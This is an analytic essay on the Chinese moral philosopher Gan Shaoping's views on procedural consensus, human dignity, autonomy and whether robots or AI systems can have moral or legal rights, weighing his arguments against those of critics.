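# Gan Shaoping on autonomy, human dignity and artificial intelligence

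## Who Gan Shaoping is and where he thinks moral rules come from

Gan Shaoping is a Chinese moral philosopher who works mainly in applied ethics, the study of practical moral conflicts in areas such as medicine, environmental policy and technology. He holds that people make moral rules through feeling, reasoning and agreement, and that they cannot find these rules in nature or deduce them from a single theory. He also holds that such agreements must respect personal autonomy, a person's capacity and right to weigh options and decide about their own life.

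Gan Shaoping took his doctorate in philosophy at Munich, headed the ethics research office at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and was a vice president of the Chinese Ethics Society, according to Guizhou University's staff profile, *Shaoping GAN* (2025). He moved to Guizhou as a distinguished professor in 2025. The profile lists eight books, including *Research on Frontier Issues in Applied Ethics* (2002), *Ethics of Human Rights* and *Ethics of Liberty*. Two others have German titles. His articles also reflect his German training, as he argues mostly with German-language philosophers.

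The works that set out his basic position do not deal with artificial intelligence, and none of the eight book titles mentions it. His writings on method use abortion, embryo research and cloning as cases. His 2025 article on nature and autonomy is about genetic enhancement and longer lives, and mentions information technology only in a list of tools for reshaping human beings. He discusses machines in a separate article, where he denies that robots can have rights.

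### What applied ethics does

Gan thinks the word "applied" misleads people. They picture a philosopher who takes a finished theory and works out what it implies for cloning or euthanasia, much as an engineer uses settled mechanics to build a bridge. In *On Applied Ethics* (论应用伦理学), a chapter of the 2002 book, he calls this the engineer model and leaves it to professional codes, which cover clear and undisputed duties such as a doctor's duty not to harm patients. He is interested in cases where two sound duties conflict and no code of conduct settles the matter, such as when a journalist owes the public the truth but publishing it will do great harm to the person in the story.

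Gan was still saying much the same two decades later. In *Applied Ethics as a Self-Contained Discipline* (探寻作为自足学科体系的应用伦理学; Gan and Jiao, 2024), an interview for the journal *Philosophical Trends*, he said the discipline should handle tensions between conflicting values and revise ethical concepts as it does so. His method is reflective equilibrium, a term from the American philosopher John Rawls. It means adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases to each other until they fit, with neither automatically taking priority. Gan uses it to seek agreement suited to the situation and does not expect it to yield moral truth, though he does believe in a universal morality that all human beings can accept.

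In the older chapter, Gan gives the moral community as an example of a concept that changed when people tried to apply it. Traditional theories, as he reads them, admitted only rational, self-governing people. This excluded embryos, infants, people with mental illness and future generations, and new medical techniques made that exclusion hard to defend. He compares the change to a court making law while enforcing it.

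### Procedural consensus

Where no single theory decides such cases, Gan proposes a procedure for deciding them, known as procedural consensus. Guizhou University credits him with originating the model. Lu Feng, a philosopher at Tsinghua University, has criticised it several times. His 2005 critique, *评应用伦理学的程序共识论* (On the Procedural Consensus Theory of Applied Ethics), traces it to the discourse ethics of Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel, in which a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it after free discussion. The two attributions are compatible, because Gan adapted this German idea about validity into a working model for applied ethics.

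Gan starts by contrasting village and modern society. In a village, people already agree because they share a tradition. In a large plural society, people disagree about how to live, and the most they can expect to share is a fair way of settling those disagreements. Gan favors discussion over drawing lots, even though lots would be quicker and also fair, because discussion leaves the decision with the people themselves, while a lottery takes no account of what they think. Autonomy is therefore a value built into the procedure.

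Autonomy cannot be the foundation of moral rules, however, because it covers only those who are able to decide. If every competent adult favoured cloning human beings because it would benefit people now alive, future people would still have had no say. Gan therefore looks for a rule that no affected party, present or absent, could reject. A duty to help the needy fails this test because the strong might refuse it, so he settles on the prohibition of harm. He admits that this rule alone does not decide hard cases such as abortion, where a ban harms the woman and permission harms the fetus.

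An ethics committee does the actual work, because a whole society cannot hold one conversation and many of its members would lack the facts. Gan cites an American survey in which 44 per cent of 130 students believed that an early embryo has a brain. The well-known committees on reproductive medicine in Britain, Australia and Canada had roughly seven to sixteen members, drawn from law, medicine, the churches and social organisations. Such a committee starts from principles that nearly all moral theories accept, instead of first choosing between Kantian and utilitarian ethics. For Gan, these principles are non-harm, autonomy, justice, responsibility and dignity.

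Its members also bring their society's convictions with them. Gan says bluntly that when interests cannot be reconciled, in public morality living people come before future people, humans before animals, and one's own group before outsiders. Against this background, the members argue and look for a compromise. Agreement by three quarters of them counts as strong consensus, and agreement by two thirds as medium consensus. If argument fails, they vote.

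Gan's own example is a 1988 American committee that had to say whether the government should fund research on tissue from aborted fetuses, in the hope of treating Parkinson's disease and other illnesses. The committee supported funding on several conditions. The decision to abort had to stay separate from the decision to donate. The woman could not be paid or know who would benefit, and she could not hear about donation until she had decided to have the abortion. Doctors could not change the timing or method of the abortion for the sake of the tissue. The members agreed on this separation for quite different reasons. Some rejected abortion itself, while others accepted it and objected only to a trade in fetal tissue. The case illustrates the model well because it shows that people need to agree only on what to do, even if they still disagree about why.

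In the same chapter, Gan writes that a moral norm cannot rest on a majority, since a majority may override an individual's moral autonomy, yet he accepts majority voting as the only peaceful way out of deadlock. A later article, *Problems of Proof in Applied Ethics* (应用伦理学的论证问题), places one safeguard before the vote and another after it. The first is a non-negotiable human-rights standpoint that ranks some rights above others, such as life above property, and bodily and mental integrity above procedural rights like a patient's right to information. Gan gives abortion and therapeutic cloning as examples of disputes that this standpoint cannot settle, because both sides appeal to human rights. The second safeguard is the chance to correct the decision after the vote. People who think it wrong can appeal to a constitutional court or protest in public, and a persuasive protest reopens the question.

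In a survey of the field, *当代中国应用伦理学研究现状及其展望* (The Present State and Prospects of Applied Ethics in Contemporary China), Lu objects that the theory contradicts itself by denying moral truth, which is relativism, and then treating freedom, democracy and human rights as beyond dispute, which is dogmatism. In *The Rise of Applied Ethics in China* (应用伦理学在中国的兴起, 2006), Gan replies to the charge of relativism that the procedure itself embodies respect for human rights, which limits the results it can produce. This answers the charge, but it relies on the same commitment to human rights that Lu calls dogmatic.

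Gan does have an argument for that commitment, which he borrows in *Problems of Proof* from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Anyone who acts needs freedom and a basic level of well-being, so as an agent I must say that I have to have them. Gewirth infers that I must therefore claim a right to them, and that others must at least not take them away. If I allowed others to take them, I would contradict my claim that I must have them. Every other agent can reason in the same way, so I must grant everyone else the same right. The step from need to right is doubtful. I can need something badly without anyone owing it to me, so a critic can accept the need and deny the right without contradiction. Gan does not close this gap, but he does argue for liberal values rather than simply assert them.

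Lu also asks, in *应用伦理学、伦理知识与生活之道* (Applied Ethics, Ethical Expertise and the Way for Living, 2007), what ethicists are for if they are no wiser about right and wrong than other citizens, since governments and the media can organise a debate without them. This goes too far, because in the 2002 chapter Gan wants committee members who know moral theory and gives ethicists the specific job of catching contradictions, circular arguments and bad analogies. Lu also finds no place in Gan's account for a philosopher who will tell the majority that it is mistaken. Here Gan concedes more than one might expect, noting that Aristotle's view of slaves as living property reflected the consensus of its day.

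### Jonas and the purposes of nature

Many people look to nature for a firmer basis for moral rules, and Gan answers them most fully in *Naturalness and Autonomy* (自然性与自主性, 2025), published in the journal *Academic Monthly*. The paper contrasts "biological conservatives", who think the natural condition of human beings has value in itself and restricts how we may change it, with "biological liberals", who leave such changes to individual choice within limits. Gan presents much of the argument as the liberals' view, but he sides with them in his summaries.

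The main conservative Gan discusses is Hans Jonas, the German-born American philosopher who wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Jonas held that nature contains purposes. In his view, a living body has ends of its own, so nobody may treat it like a set of machine parts. He thought technology ran out of control, and the ecological crisis followed, because modern people stopped seeing nature as a source of order and began seeing it as material for unlimited use. His solution was to base responsibility once more on a nature that has purposes.

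Gan had already examined the reasoning behind this in *Problems of Proof*. Jonas argues that existence has purposes, that a purpose is a good, and that a good ought to be protected. His evidence is that anyone who sees a helpless newborn grasps at once that it has value and that someone must look after it, so in this case at least, a fact and a duty coincide. Jonas extended the idea to future generations and to the living world as a whole. At the time, Gan found no strict argument in this, only the intuition of a loving parent, but he valued the result, because duties to people who can never give us anything back are hard to explain in theories that derive duties from a contract.

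By 2025 Gan treats Jonas only as an opponent. Liberals reply that natural processes have no aims and are neither good nor evil, and that whatever value nature has, people have given it. They also argue that morality presupposes freedom, which in nature only human beings have. People can act against even their strongest natural impulses, including self-preservation, and sacrifice their lives for others. Gan cites the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's remark that those who appeal to nature as a fixed standard are trying to avoid the work of judging and the responsibility for it.

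Gan is partly right, since earthquakes and infections are natural and nobody takes instruction from them. But his point about freedom shows only that duties belong to free beings, not that duties can only be about free beings or the things they happen to value. Jonas's baby is not free in the relevant sense, yet Gan's own rule against harm protects babies.

### How people make norms

Gan's positive account is the more original part of the article. He thinks conservatives who argue from "this is natural" to "this is right" go wrong by assuming that nature already contains both facts and norms, so that no step from one to the other is needed. Philosophers usually call such arguments the naturalistic fallacy and object to the step from what is to what ought to be, but Gan does not object to the step itself. In his view, if facts and norms meet anywhere, it must be in a being that belongs to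 the natural world and also sets norms, and humans are the only such beings he knows of.

Gan uses two scenes to illustrate how feeling first connects fact to obligation. Someone who watches a sunrise can describe it calmly, and no duty follows. Someone who watches a murder is too outraged to describe it calmly and demands to know how it could happen. This outrage is part of how the witness perceives the event from the start.

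It has limits, because people can feel differently at the same sight, and people who all condemn murder in general may still disagree about a killing meant to prevent something worse. Gan says the difficulty at that stage is a conflict between one "ought" and another, no longer the gap between "is" and "ought". To resolve it, people have to reason together, look closely at the case and its circumstances, weigh the duties against each other, and arrive at a norm they can all recognise. This is the same work the committee does, and Gan has now explained where its raw material comes from.

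Gan's murder scene is close to Jonas's example of the baby, because in both a person looks at a fact and feels a demand. Jonas locates the demand in the child, while Gan locates it in the human response. But Gan's position is hard to square with his description of the victim as someone who ought to have had protection. If the witness is outraged because the victim had a claim, then the claim existed before the outrage, and the witness has recognised a norm rather than created one. Gan could answer that earlier generations made the norm and the witness learned it, but he does not say so in the article.

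Gan is just as firm with Habermas, an ally whose discourse ethics underlies procedural consensus. Habermas came to argue that the unmanipulated beginning of each human life supports our understanding of ourselves as equals, and he called for an ethics of the species to protect it. Gan regards this as a retreat to the conservative side. He argues that humanity as a species cannot act or answer for its acts as a company or an association can, because it has no organisation or way of making decisions. It cannot notice a wrong or reflect on itself, so Gan considers an ethics of the species to be an ethics without a subject, useful at most as a warning about irreversible risks.

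Natural facts still play a modest role, because people may consult them when working out a norm. Gan's example is health. If "healthy" meant "as good as I would like to be", every shortcoming would count as an illness and treatment would never end. With the older meaning, a body that is whole and in working order, doctors and patients can judge when they have done enough. People adopt that standard because it serves them, and Gan thinks they may go beyond it as long as they respect autonomy, do not harm others and act justly.

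## What Gan means by autonomy and human dignity

Gan has defined human dignity in two ways. In an article published in Chinese in 2008 and in English in 2009, he defined it as a right that protects people from insult. In his 2025 article on naturalness and autonomy, he identified autonomy as the substance of dignity. For healthy adults, the two definitions often cover the same wrongs, because overriding people's decisions usually humiliates them too. The definitions differ for infants and people with advanced dementia, who can make few or no decisions but can easily be degraded.

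### A right to be free from insult

Gan spent the summer of 2007 in Munich, while German philosophers, lawyers and theologians were arguing about dignity. The first article of the German constitution makes human dignity inviolable but does not define it. In *Recent Developments in German Applied Ethics* (德国应用伦理学近况, 2007), Gan reported that theologians invoked human dignity against embryonic stem cell research, while its supporters invoked the dignity of the patients it might help. Both sides in the euthanasia debate also appealed to dignity, one to defend a right to choose one's death and the other to defend the unconditional protection of life.

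He also described two German court cases. A 2005 law allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner before it could hit a city. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006, partly because the state would be using the passengers as a tool for saving other people. In Frankfurt, a deputy police chief ordered officers to threaten a man who had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy. The man then revealed that the boy was dead and where the body was. A court convicted the deputy chief of violating the kidnapper's dignity. Gan thought this showed a harsh devotion to principle and little regard for people's justified feelings. Such disputes led the legal philosopher Norbert Hoerster to propose dropping the word "dignity" from ethics, because he thought it had no descriptive content.

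Gan chose to keep the word "dignity" and define it more narrowly. In *Human dignity as a right* (Gan, 2009), he first rejects three older accounts, whose defects he calls obvious. The first is "attribution-dignity", a label that fits the Christian belief that people have inner worth because God made them in his image. The second ties dignity to autonomy or to moral achievement. The third is the Kantian idea that people have dignity as ends in themselves.

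Ren Chou, a philosopher at Southwest University in Chongqing, summarised Gan's reasoning in *The Concept of Dignity in Human Rights* (人权视阈的尊严理念, 2009). Gan agrees with the older accounts that dignity rests on a feature of human beings, but he thinks autonomy and morality are the wrong features. He chooses vulnerability, which covers more people and does not require them to do anything. The defect of the autonomy account is therefore that it leaves people out, and an account based on moral achievement must leave out even more.

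The main complaint against the idea of an inborn worth is that it is vague, a problem Ren thinks Gan's definition fixes. The Kantian formula is similarly vague. It forbids using a person merely as a tool, but employers and governments use people every day, and somebody still has to decide when they are treating people merely as tools.

Gan's own argument starts from two meanings of dignity, preserving the self and avoiding insult. He considers it hard to say how far a person's self is intact, but easy to tell whether someone has insulted that person. If everyone has a right not to be insulted, then everyone has dignity, and no one needs any further property to have it. The Chinese word he uses for insult, 侮辱, also covers humiliation, so he means degrading treatment as well as rude remarks.

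This makes dignity one human right among others. International documents usually treat it as the basis of the others, as in the Vienna Declaration of 1993, which derives all human rights from the dignity and worth of the person. That derivation fails if dignity is only a right against insult. A burglar who robs a house while its owner is away violates the owner's right to property without humiliating anyone, so humiliation cannot explain why burglary is wrong. Gan therefore bases human rights on mutual agreement instead. At a conference in Taiwan in 2006, he supported the German philosopher Otfried Höffe's version, in which people recognise one another's basic interests in exchange for the protection of their own. He still gives dignity a special place among rights because it expresses a basic demand of the individual self.

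### Autonomy as the substance of dignity

Autonomy is usually defined as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by one's own reasons and motives, free of manipulation (*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). Gan (2025) puts more weight on choice, and since a free choice can turn out badly, accepting autonomy means accepting some risk.

He also connects it with authenticity, which he separates from naturalness. A person's natural state is how they happen to be, while authenticity is their own picture of who they ought to be. People may change a body or temperament that does not match that picture, even if they are not ill and others find the result abnormal. Gan takes from John Stuart Mill the idea that improving oneself may even be a duty.

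Gan then writes that autonomy makes up the substance of human dignity. Elsewhere in the article, he says that a person's mental potential and capacity for autonomy help to constitute dignity, which fits this claim. But in his closing remarks he says that dignity supports autonomy, which is odd if dignity consists of autonomy. Perhaps he only means that societies that take dignity seriously leave people free to run their own lives.

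This was not a new idea for him. In *The People-Oriented Idea of the Value of Life* (以人为本的生命价值理念, 2005), Gan had already written that respecting people's dignity means recognising them as subjects who can decide for themselves. He used the idea to explain why police may not torture a suspect even when torture would solve the case sooner, since it attacks the suspect's free will and integrity of mind. (He seems to have had less sympathy for this principle when he wrote about the Frankfurt police two years later.)

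Gan's other writings are not fully consistent on how autonomy relates to dignity. His 2002 book on applied ethics lists autonomy and dignity as separate principles for an ethics committee, and in 2008 he denies that dignity rests on autonomy. Yet in *Two Philosophical Controversies about the Concept of Human Rights* (关于人权概念的两个哲学论争, 2009), he quotes the German philosophers Christoph Menke and Arnd Pollmann, who place the idea of a subject free to lead his or her own life at the core of modern dignity. Gan builds on the quotation without objecting to it.

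Gan also comments on an essay about Kant by the German philosopher Friedo Ricken. Ricken imagines rational people making moral laws together and argues that, for Kant, they would most want to guarantee human dignity, ahead of fairness or care for the weak. Gan calls this the most significant part of the essay. He agrees that dignity means treating a person as an end, absolutely and unconditionally, even if the person is no use to us. This is one of the accounts he rejects in *Human dignity as a right*, and giving dignity absolute priority is hard to reconcile with treating it as one right among many.

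Gan's work usually links dignity with self-determination, so the definition in terms of insult looks like an exception. Saying that Gan held one view in 2009 and had replaced it by 2025 would therefore be too simple. One could try to combine the two accounts by saying that people are vulnerable in their will as well as in their bodies. Contempt for someone's decisions would then be a kind of insult, and in adults the right would mainly protect autonomy.

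I doubt this works, because the two definitions fit different wrongs. A doctor who lies to a patient about her diagnosis out of kindness takes a decision away from her but may feel and show no contempt. A shopkeeper who racially abuses a customer and then serves him has humiliated him but left his choices unchanged. The doctor violates dignity more clearly under the 2025 definition, and the shopkeeper does so under the 2009 one.

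### What people may not choose

Gan sets out the limits of autonomy in reply to transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits and would let each person decide how far to go. He agrees with them that the state should protect people's right to decide how to live, including what to do with their own bodies. But in his view, people must respect justice and may not harm others or make choices that destroy their own autonomy.

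Gan treats justice as a fairly loose limit. He admits that people who enhance their genes or take pills that improve their mathematics would gain an unfair advantage. But he regards exact equality of opportunity as a fantasy, because it would require everyone to be born with the same health, intelligence and diligence. A state that tried to achieve it would need a huge apparatus for controlling people. When liberty and equality conflict, he ranks liberty first, and he would object only to serious damage to equal opportunity.

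The ban on self-destroying choices is stricter, and Gan explains it with three pairs of cases. We may sell our labour but not sell ourselves into slavery, because that would end our autonomy completely. We may smoke and drink, even though both are addictive and unhealthy, but not take drugs, because an addict loses control of himself. We may sell our work but not our organs, because losing an organ would greatly restrict our ability to act autonomously. He adds that individuals cannot prevent such losses alone, so laws are needed.

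Gan's best example is selling oneself into slavery. Mill argued similarly that freedom does not include the freedom to give it up. Selling one's labour is different because a worker can resign, whereas people who sell themselves into slavery can make no free decisions afterwards.

Drugs are a harder case because the argument depends on facts about addiction. Some people use illegal drugs without losing control of their lives, and some drinkers lose control completely, so a test based on loss of control would not separate alcohol from illegal drugs as a group. Gan could say that the law must go by how often each substance leads to dependence, but that would base the limit on risk, when he presents it as a matter of principle.

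The organ example is weaker still. Most people who give up a kidney can go on planning and deciding as before. A donor also loses the same organ as a seller, so the argument would forbid a mother to give a kidney to her child. If selling organs is wrong, it is probably because poor people would sell only for lack of an acceptable alternative. Gan could make that case under justice without claiming that a person with one kidney is less autonomous.

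His views on death are harder to reconcile with the rule, because death ends a person's autonomy completely. In the 2005 article, Gan accepts that a mentally healthy person with an incurable illness may choose euthanasia to escape unbearable suffering. He also admires people who freely give their lives for others, but insists that nobody has a duty to do so. In cases of ordinary suicide, he puts the right to life before self-determination and thinks bystanders should help, since the despair behind it can often be relieved. In 2025 he still counts a dignified death among the things people may decide for themselves.

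A narrower rule would fit most of these judgments, though not the organ example. Perhaps people may not put themselves under a power that will go on controlling their lives and that they can no longer refuse. An owner controls a slave and a drug controls an addict, but nothing controls a person who has died. This reading would also fit Gan's later complaint about "determination by others" (异在决定), in which one person shapes another's life without giving that person a chance to accept or refuse.

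The narrower rule would also explain why Gan lets adults limit themselves in other ways. He discusses medical treatments that might strengthen people's moral feelings and make them less likely to do wrong. The British philosopher John Harris objects that such treatment takes away our freedom to make mistakes. Gan replies that adults exercise freedom when they choose the treatment, and he would leave the decision to the individual.

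### An infant and a person with dementia

If a nurse in a care home mocks a man with advanced dementia, undresses him in a corridor and films him for her friends, almost everyone would say she has degraded him, even though he does not understand what is happening and will not remember it. Almost everyone would say the same of a parent who made similar videos of a baby, and a good definition of dignity should explain why.

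The 2009 definition seems to fit these cases well. The man and the baby are both extremely vulnerable. In the article on the two controversies, Gan describes human rights as belonging to every member of the human community, whatever their capacity to act, so if dignity is a human right, both of them have it.

Ren objects that a right against insult presupposes a sense of shame, which infants and patients in a vegetative state do not have. He adds that insult is harder to recognise than Gan believes, because people differ about what is shameful, and some are proud of what others would find degrading.

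Gan could reply that an insult does not have to hurt anyone's feelings. Taking a humiliating photograph of a sleeping person wrongs her even before she wakes up and sees it. But if feelings do not determine what counts as an insult, something else must, and the obvious candidate is the treatment that a human being deserves. Gan would then need an idea of human standing that comes before the right, which is close to the inborn worth he wanted to do without. He might instead let society settle the standard by agreement, as he does with other norms, but then the baby and the man would depend on other people to say what humiliates them.

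A more basic problem with the 2025 definition is that a newborn has no autonomy yet and a person with advanced dementia has lost most of it. In the same article, Gan writes that awareness of human dignity secures a humane life for every person, so he clearly wants dignity to cover everyone, but autonomy alone does not extend it to these people.

Gan had worked out an argument about infants almost twenty years earlier, in *The Boundary of Human Rights* (当代伦理学前沿探索中的人权边界, 2006). He starts from contractualism, the theory that moral rules are an agreement among people who protect one another's interests. The German philosopher Peter Stemmer admits people to this agreement only if they have interests, reason and the capacity to act, which excludes infants. The usual remedy is that adults care about children and promise one another to treat them well, so a person who hurts a child wrongs the other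 adults. Gan finds this too weak, because some adults may not care about children, and in a catastrophe most adults might put other interests first.

Gan's solution starts from the fact that each of us survived because parents and others looked after us before we could agree to anything or refuse their care. He infers that we have a special interest, as basic as the interest in our own lives, in passing the same unconditional care on to infants. Infants therefore have the same protection as the people who make the agreement. He also mentions their potential to become rational adults, which distinguishes them from animals.

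The premise is true and rather moving, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Someone may owe their life to care they never asked for and still feel no interest in caring for anyone, and some people do abandon children. Gan has shown that nobody would be around to make agreements if earlier generations had all abandoned their children. This gives adults a good reason to protect infants, but it does not prove that every adult has the interest he describes.

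Gan does not discuss dementia there, and the argument from potential does not cover a man with advanced dementia, who will not become rational again. The argument from care might, since he may have raised the people who now look after him, and every adult who makes the agreement could end up in his position. These are reasons to give him rights, but they do not show that he has autonomy, so they do not show that he has dignity in Gan's 2025 sense.

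Another approach is to follow the man's earlier decisions. In the 2007 report, Gan noted that seven million Germans had signed documents stating what they wanted if they lost consciousness or reached some other extreme condition, and that people could interpret these documents in different ways. Doctors might learn from a similar document whether the man wanted a feeding tube, which a right against insult may not settle. The document would probably not cover corridors and cameras, though, and a baby has no earlier wishes to consult.

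The 2009 definition therefore handles these two cases better. Zhang Rongnan, a philosopher at East China Normal University, reaches a similar view in *Regrounding Dignity through Embodiment* (以具身性重新为尊严奠基). She argues that the Western tradition from Cicero to Kant tied dignity to reason and so neglected human dependence and vulnerability. She starts instead from the fact that people have bodies that need care, and argues that society must give all citizens the conditions that protect them from humiliation.

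### Whether "dignity" is too vague for AI ethics

Hoerster's complaint that dignity is an empty word has returned in the ethics of artificial intelligence. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, point out that the European Union's AI Act mentions dignity six times, as both a value and a right, without defining it. A United Nations report links dignity to many dangers, including manipulation, discrimination and surveillance. Writers have used dignity both to defend and to oppose robots that care for old people.

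Part of the confusion comes from the two meanings of "dignity". Status dignity depends on rank, good manners or virtue, so some people have more of it than others and anyone can lose it. Intrinsic dignity belongs to all human beings and nobody can take it away, so it is unclear how an autonomous weapon or any other machine could threaten it. Rueda and colleagues allow that critics may simply mean that someone treated people as if they had no dignity. They also complain that "dignity" is often a slogan, or a stand-in for more specific concerns such as autonomy, equality and the avoidance of harm, which they would rather people named directly.

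Gan's 2009 definition deals well with the puzzle about losing dignity, because a person keeps a right even when someone violates it. If someone steals my bicycle, they violate my right to it, but I still have that right. In the same way, everyone can have dignity equally and permanently even though others sometimes violate it. So the definition does not imply, as Ren thinks it does, that a person who suffers an insult has lost dignity.

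Under this definition, critics of a technology also have to show who suffers humiliation and how. If a robot washes an old woman, for example, one person may find it degrading for a machine to handle her like an object, while another would be more embarrassed to have a stranger do it. The definition does not settle that disagreement, but it makes it easier to discuss, because one can ask the woman herself.

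Under this definition, many familiar complaints are no longer about dignity. A program that secretly collects data about people may violate their privacy without humiliating them, and a bank's system that wrongly refuses a loan may be unjust without insulting the applicant. Rueda and colleagues would presumably welcome this, since critics would have to talk about privacy or injustice instead. Readers who want dignity to support a general case against automation will find the definition too narrow.

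The 2025 account is more exposed to their objection. If the substance of dignity is autonomy, a critic who says that a hiring program violates applicants' dignity could say "autonomy" instead with very little change in meaning.

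## Why Gan denies that machines can have rights

In 2017 the journal *Studies in Ethics* (伦理学研究) published Gan's article *How Could Robots Possibly Have Rights?* (机器人怎么可能拥有权利). Gan meant the question rhetorically, but others took it seriously. Saudi Arabia made a robot named Sophia a citizen that same year.

Yang Tongjin (2020), a philosopher at Guangxi University who takes the opposite side, outlines the argument in *The Continuing Expansion of the Scope of Moral Concern* (道德关怀范围的持续扩展). According to this argument, a robot may follow human moral principles and still not be a moral agent, because it does not understand them and does not act on them, but only runs prewritten software. Yang summarises the argument in a single sentence and attributes it jointly to Gan and two other philosophers, Lei Ruipeng and Feng Junyan, so the summary gives only the general reasoning and not Gan's own wording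 or defence.

It is also about agency, while Gan's title is about rights. Getting from one to the other takes further premises. Gan's 2025 article on naturalness supplies some, although it does not discuss machines. A reader could put the argument together like this:

1. Morality exists only where beings can choose freely, and a free choice includes the option of doing wrong.
2. Only human beings can choose in this way.
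3. Human beings have dignity because of their mental life and their ability to make rational decisions, and nothing else has it.
4. Moral rights protect dignity and autonomy.
5. A machine has neither, so it has no moral rights.

Gan states the first three premises, partly as the view of the liberals he sides with. The fourth is an inference. It does not perfectly fit his position, because elsewhere he bases human rights on mutual agreement.

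### Free choice and programming

Gan explains the first premise with a case about children. Suppose parents could alter a future child's genes so that the child would only ever do good. Gan thinks this would be completely wrong, because people who can only do good have lost the ability to choose between good and evil. He does not apply this reasoning to machines, but it implies that an engineer who makes a robot safe by making it incapable of harming anyone also keeps it from being a moral agent. Yang believes that robots can become moral agents, yet he wants their software to contain a rule against killing any human being. These aims are in tension, though blocking one option does not remove every choice. Many decent people could never bring themselves to kill a stranger, and they still decide freely about most other things.

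The second premise needs more support. When Gan says that only human beings are free, he is comparing them with the rest of nature, so machines require a separate argument. The obvious argument is that a robot merely runs its program. That fits software in which engineers write every rule, but a large language model acquires most of its behaviour in training, and its makers often cannot explain a particular answer. Outside causes alone cannot rule out freedom in a machine, because people do not choose their genes or upbringing, and Gan still calls people free while accepting that genes shape their impulses.

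Yang takes this point further, arguing that earlier conditions also determine human moral decisions, so people and robots differ less than they seem to. But if such causes rule out freedom, then people aren't free either, and that doesn't show that robots are free.

Nan Xing, a philosopher at Peking University, offers a better test in *Do Artificial Agents Have Free Will?* (2021). It builds on the theory of "reactive attitudes", which connects freedom with responses such as resentment and gratitude. Nan thinks AI systems can meet two conditions for a practical kind of freedom, because their behaviour can be unpredictable and their goals can conflict. They have serious difficulty meeting a third condition, which is that both sides recognise the same expectations and demands. When a friend breaks a promise, we complain because we both accept that promises are binding. A customer may be just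 as annoyed when a booking system cancels an appointment, but it is doubtful that the system accepts any demand that it has failed to meet.

This argument is close to the point about understanding in Yang's summary, and it gives Gan a better reason to deny machines rights than the fact that they are programmed. His own account of norms offers another. If outrage at a murder first connects the fact with a duty, a system that labels the murder correctly but feels nothing has no starting point of its own and can only repeat norms that began with people's outrage. But both arguments depend on what present machines are like, and neither proves that no machine could ever share a demand or feel anything.

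Li Jianhua (2024), in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, goes further than Nan. He holds that robots can take part in ethical life through their programs but are never true ethical subjects, because they lack self-awareness and cannot explain their actions. The second reason is now weak, because language models readily explain their actions. Those explanations may be inaccurate, but people also make up reasons for their actions afterwards.

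### Agency, moral status and legal rights

Even if no machine is a moral agent, a machine might still have moral status, and the law might still have good reason to give it rights. An infant, for example, cannot be held responsible for anything, but it has moral status because how we treat it matters for its own sake. The law also lets companies own property and sign contracts, though hardly anyone thinks that closing a company down wrongs the company itself.

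Yang takes the distinction between moral agency and moral status from environmental ethics. A moral agent can tell right from wrong, weigh reasons, act on a decision and answer for failing to do so. To have moral status, a being need only have a welfare or conditions of life that an agent can improve or damage. Agency is therefore sufficient but not necessary for moral concern. Gan has to accept this because he gives infants the same protection as adults, so a robot's failure to understand moral principles cannot by itself show that it has no rights.

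Gan's reasons for protecting infants do not apply to robots. One reason is that every adult once depended on unconditional care as an infant, but no adult was ever a robot. The other is that infants can grow into rational adults, whereas a simple robot does not grow into the cleverer one that an engineer may replace it with.

The possibility that a machine could suffer is harder for Gan to deal with, because he wrote in 2009 that dignity rests on vulnerability. A machine that could feel humiliation would be vulnerable even if it never made a free decision. His later definition ties dignity to autonomy instead. Gan meant both definitions for human beings, but only the later one gives a reason for denying such a machine dignity.

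Legal rights are different, because lawmakers can give them to almost anything. Kamil Mamak makes this point in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (2021) with the (probably false) story that the emperor Caligula made his horse a consul. Ships have also had legal status, because there was a need for it. The question in Gan's title makes sense only for moral rights, since a parliament could give machines legal rights just by passing a law.

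It is still an open question whether such a law would be wise. Shi Guanbin (2019), a law professor at Hainan University, argues in *On the Civil Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能民事主体资格论) that nothing in legal theory prevents it. He would require insurance that works like a company's registered capital, so that an AI system had its own money to pay for damage. He sees no urgency while existing law is adequate, and he thinks the decision should depend on whether the change benefits people.

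Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025) reject the idea in *Ontology Analysis on the Subject Qualification of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They object that punishment does not work on a machine. A court could order a program deleted and call it a death sentence, but this would not deter other programs or console the victim's family. They also fear that manufacturers would use the machine's legal status to shift blame from themselves.

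Shi's insurance scheme is compatible with Gan's moral view, because its purpose is to compensate people. An ethics committee of the kind Gan describes could recommend it without deciding whether a robot has dignity. The objection about blame is more serious, and it would apply even if everyone agreed that the robot had no moral status.

### If a company can be a moral agent

Gan grants, when he argues against an ethics of the species, that an organised group can be a moral agent because it has a structure and procedures for making decisions. A company has no brain or feelings of its own, so he cannot be requiring every moral agent to have a biological mind. His concession therefore seems to allow machines to be moral agents too.

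Many AI systems now have structure and procedures too. A firm may run several AI agents, one to draft a plan, another to check it against written rules and a third to approve the spending. Such a system also records its decisions more thoroughly than most boards of directors. If procedures make the board an agent, Gan needs to explain why they do not make the software one too.

Yang makes a similar comparison with companies. Nobody can look inside a company for a motive, so people judge it by whether its conduct respects accepted principles and other people's interests. Yang would judge robots the same way. But people can assess the effects of almost anything, including a dam or a medicine, without treating it as an agent, so judging a robot by its conduct does not by itself make it responsible for that conduct.

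Gan could reply with an argument from Li Ling and colleagues, who hold that a company counts as a legal person only because human beings organise it and carry out its decisions. On this view, an agent requires both free beings and a procedure for making decisions, and Gan's remark about groups describes only one of these. Humanity as a whole lacks the procedure, while a set of AI agents has one but contains no free beings. A company has both, and its members can notice that a plan is wrong and object to it at a meeting.

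This reply is consistent, and it gives a sensible answer in an intermediate case. Suppose a company's directors sign whatever its AI system recommends without reading it. The company still has a board, but nobody on it is deciding anything. On this view, the company has become less of a moral agent, and the directors are to blame for letting that happen.

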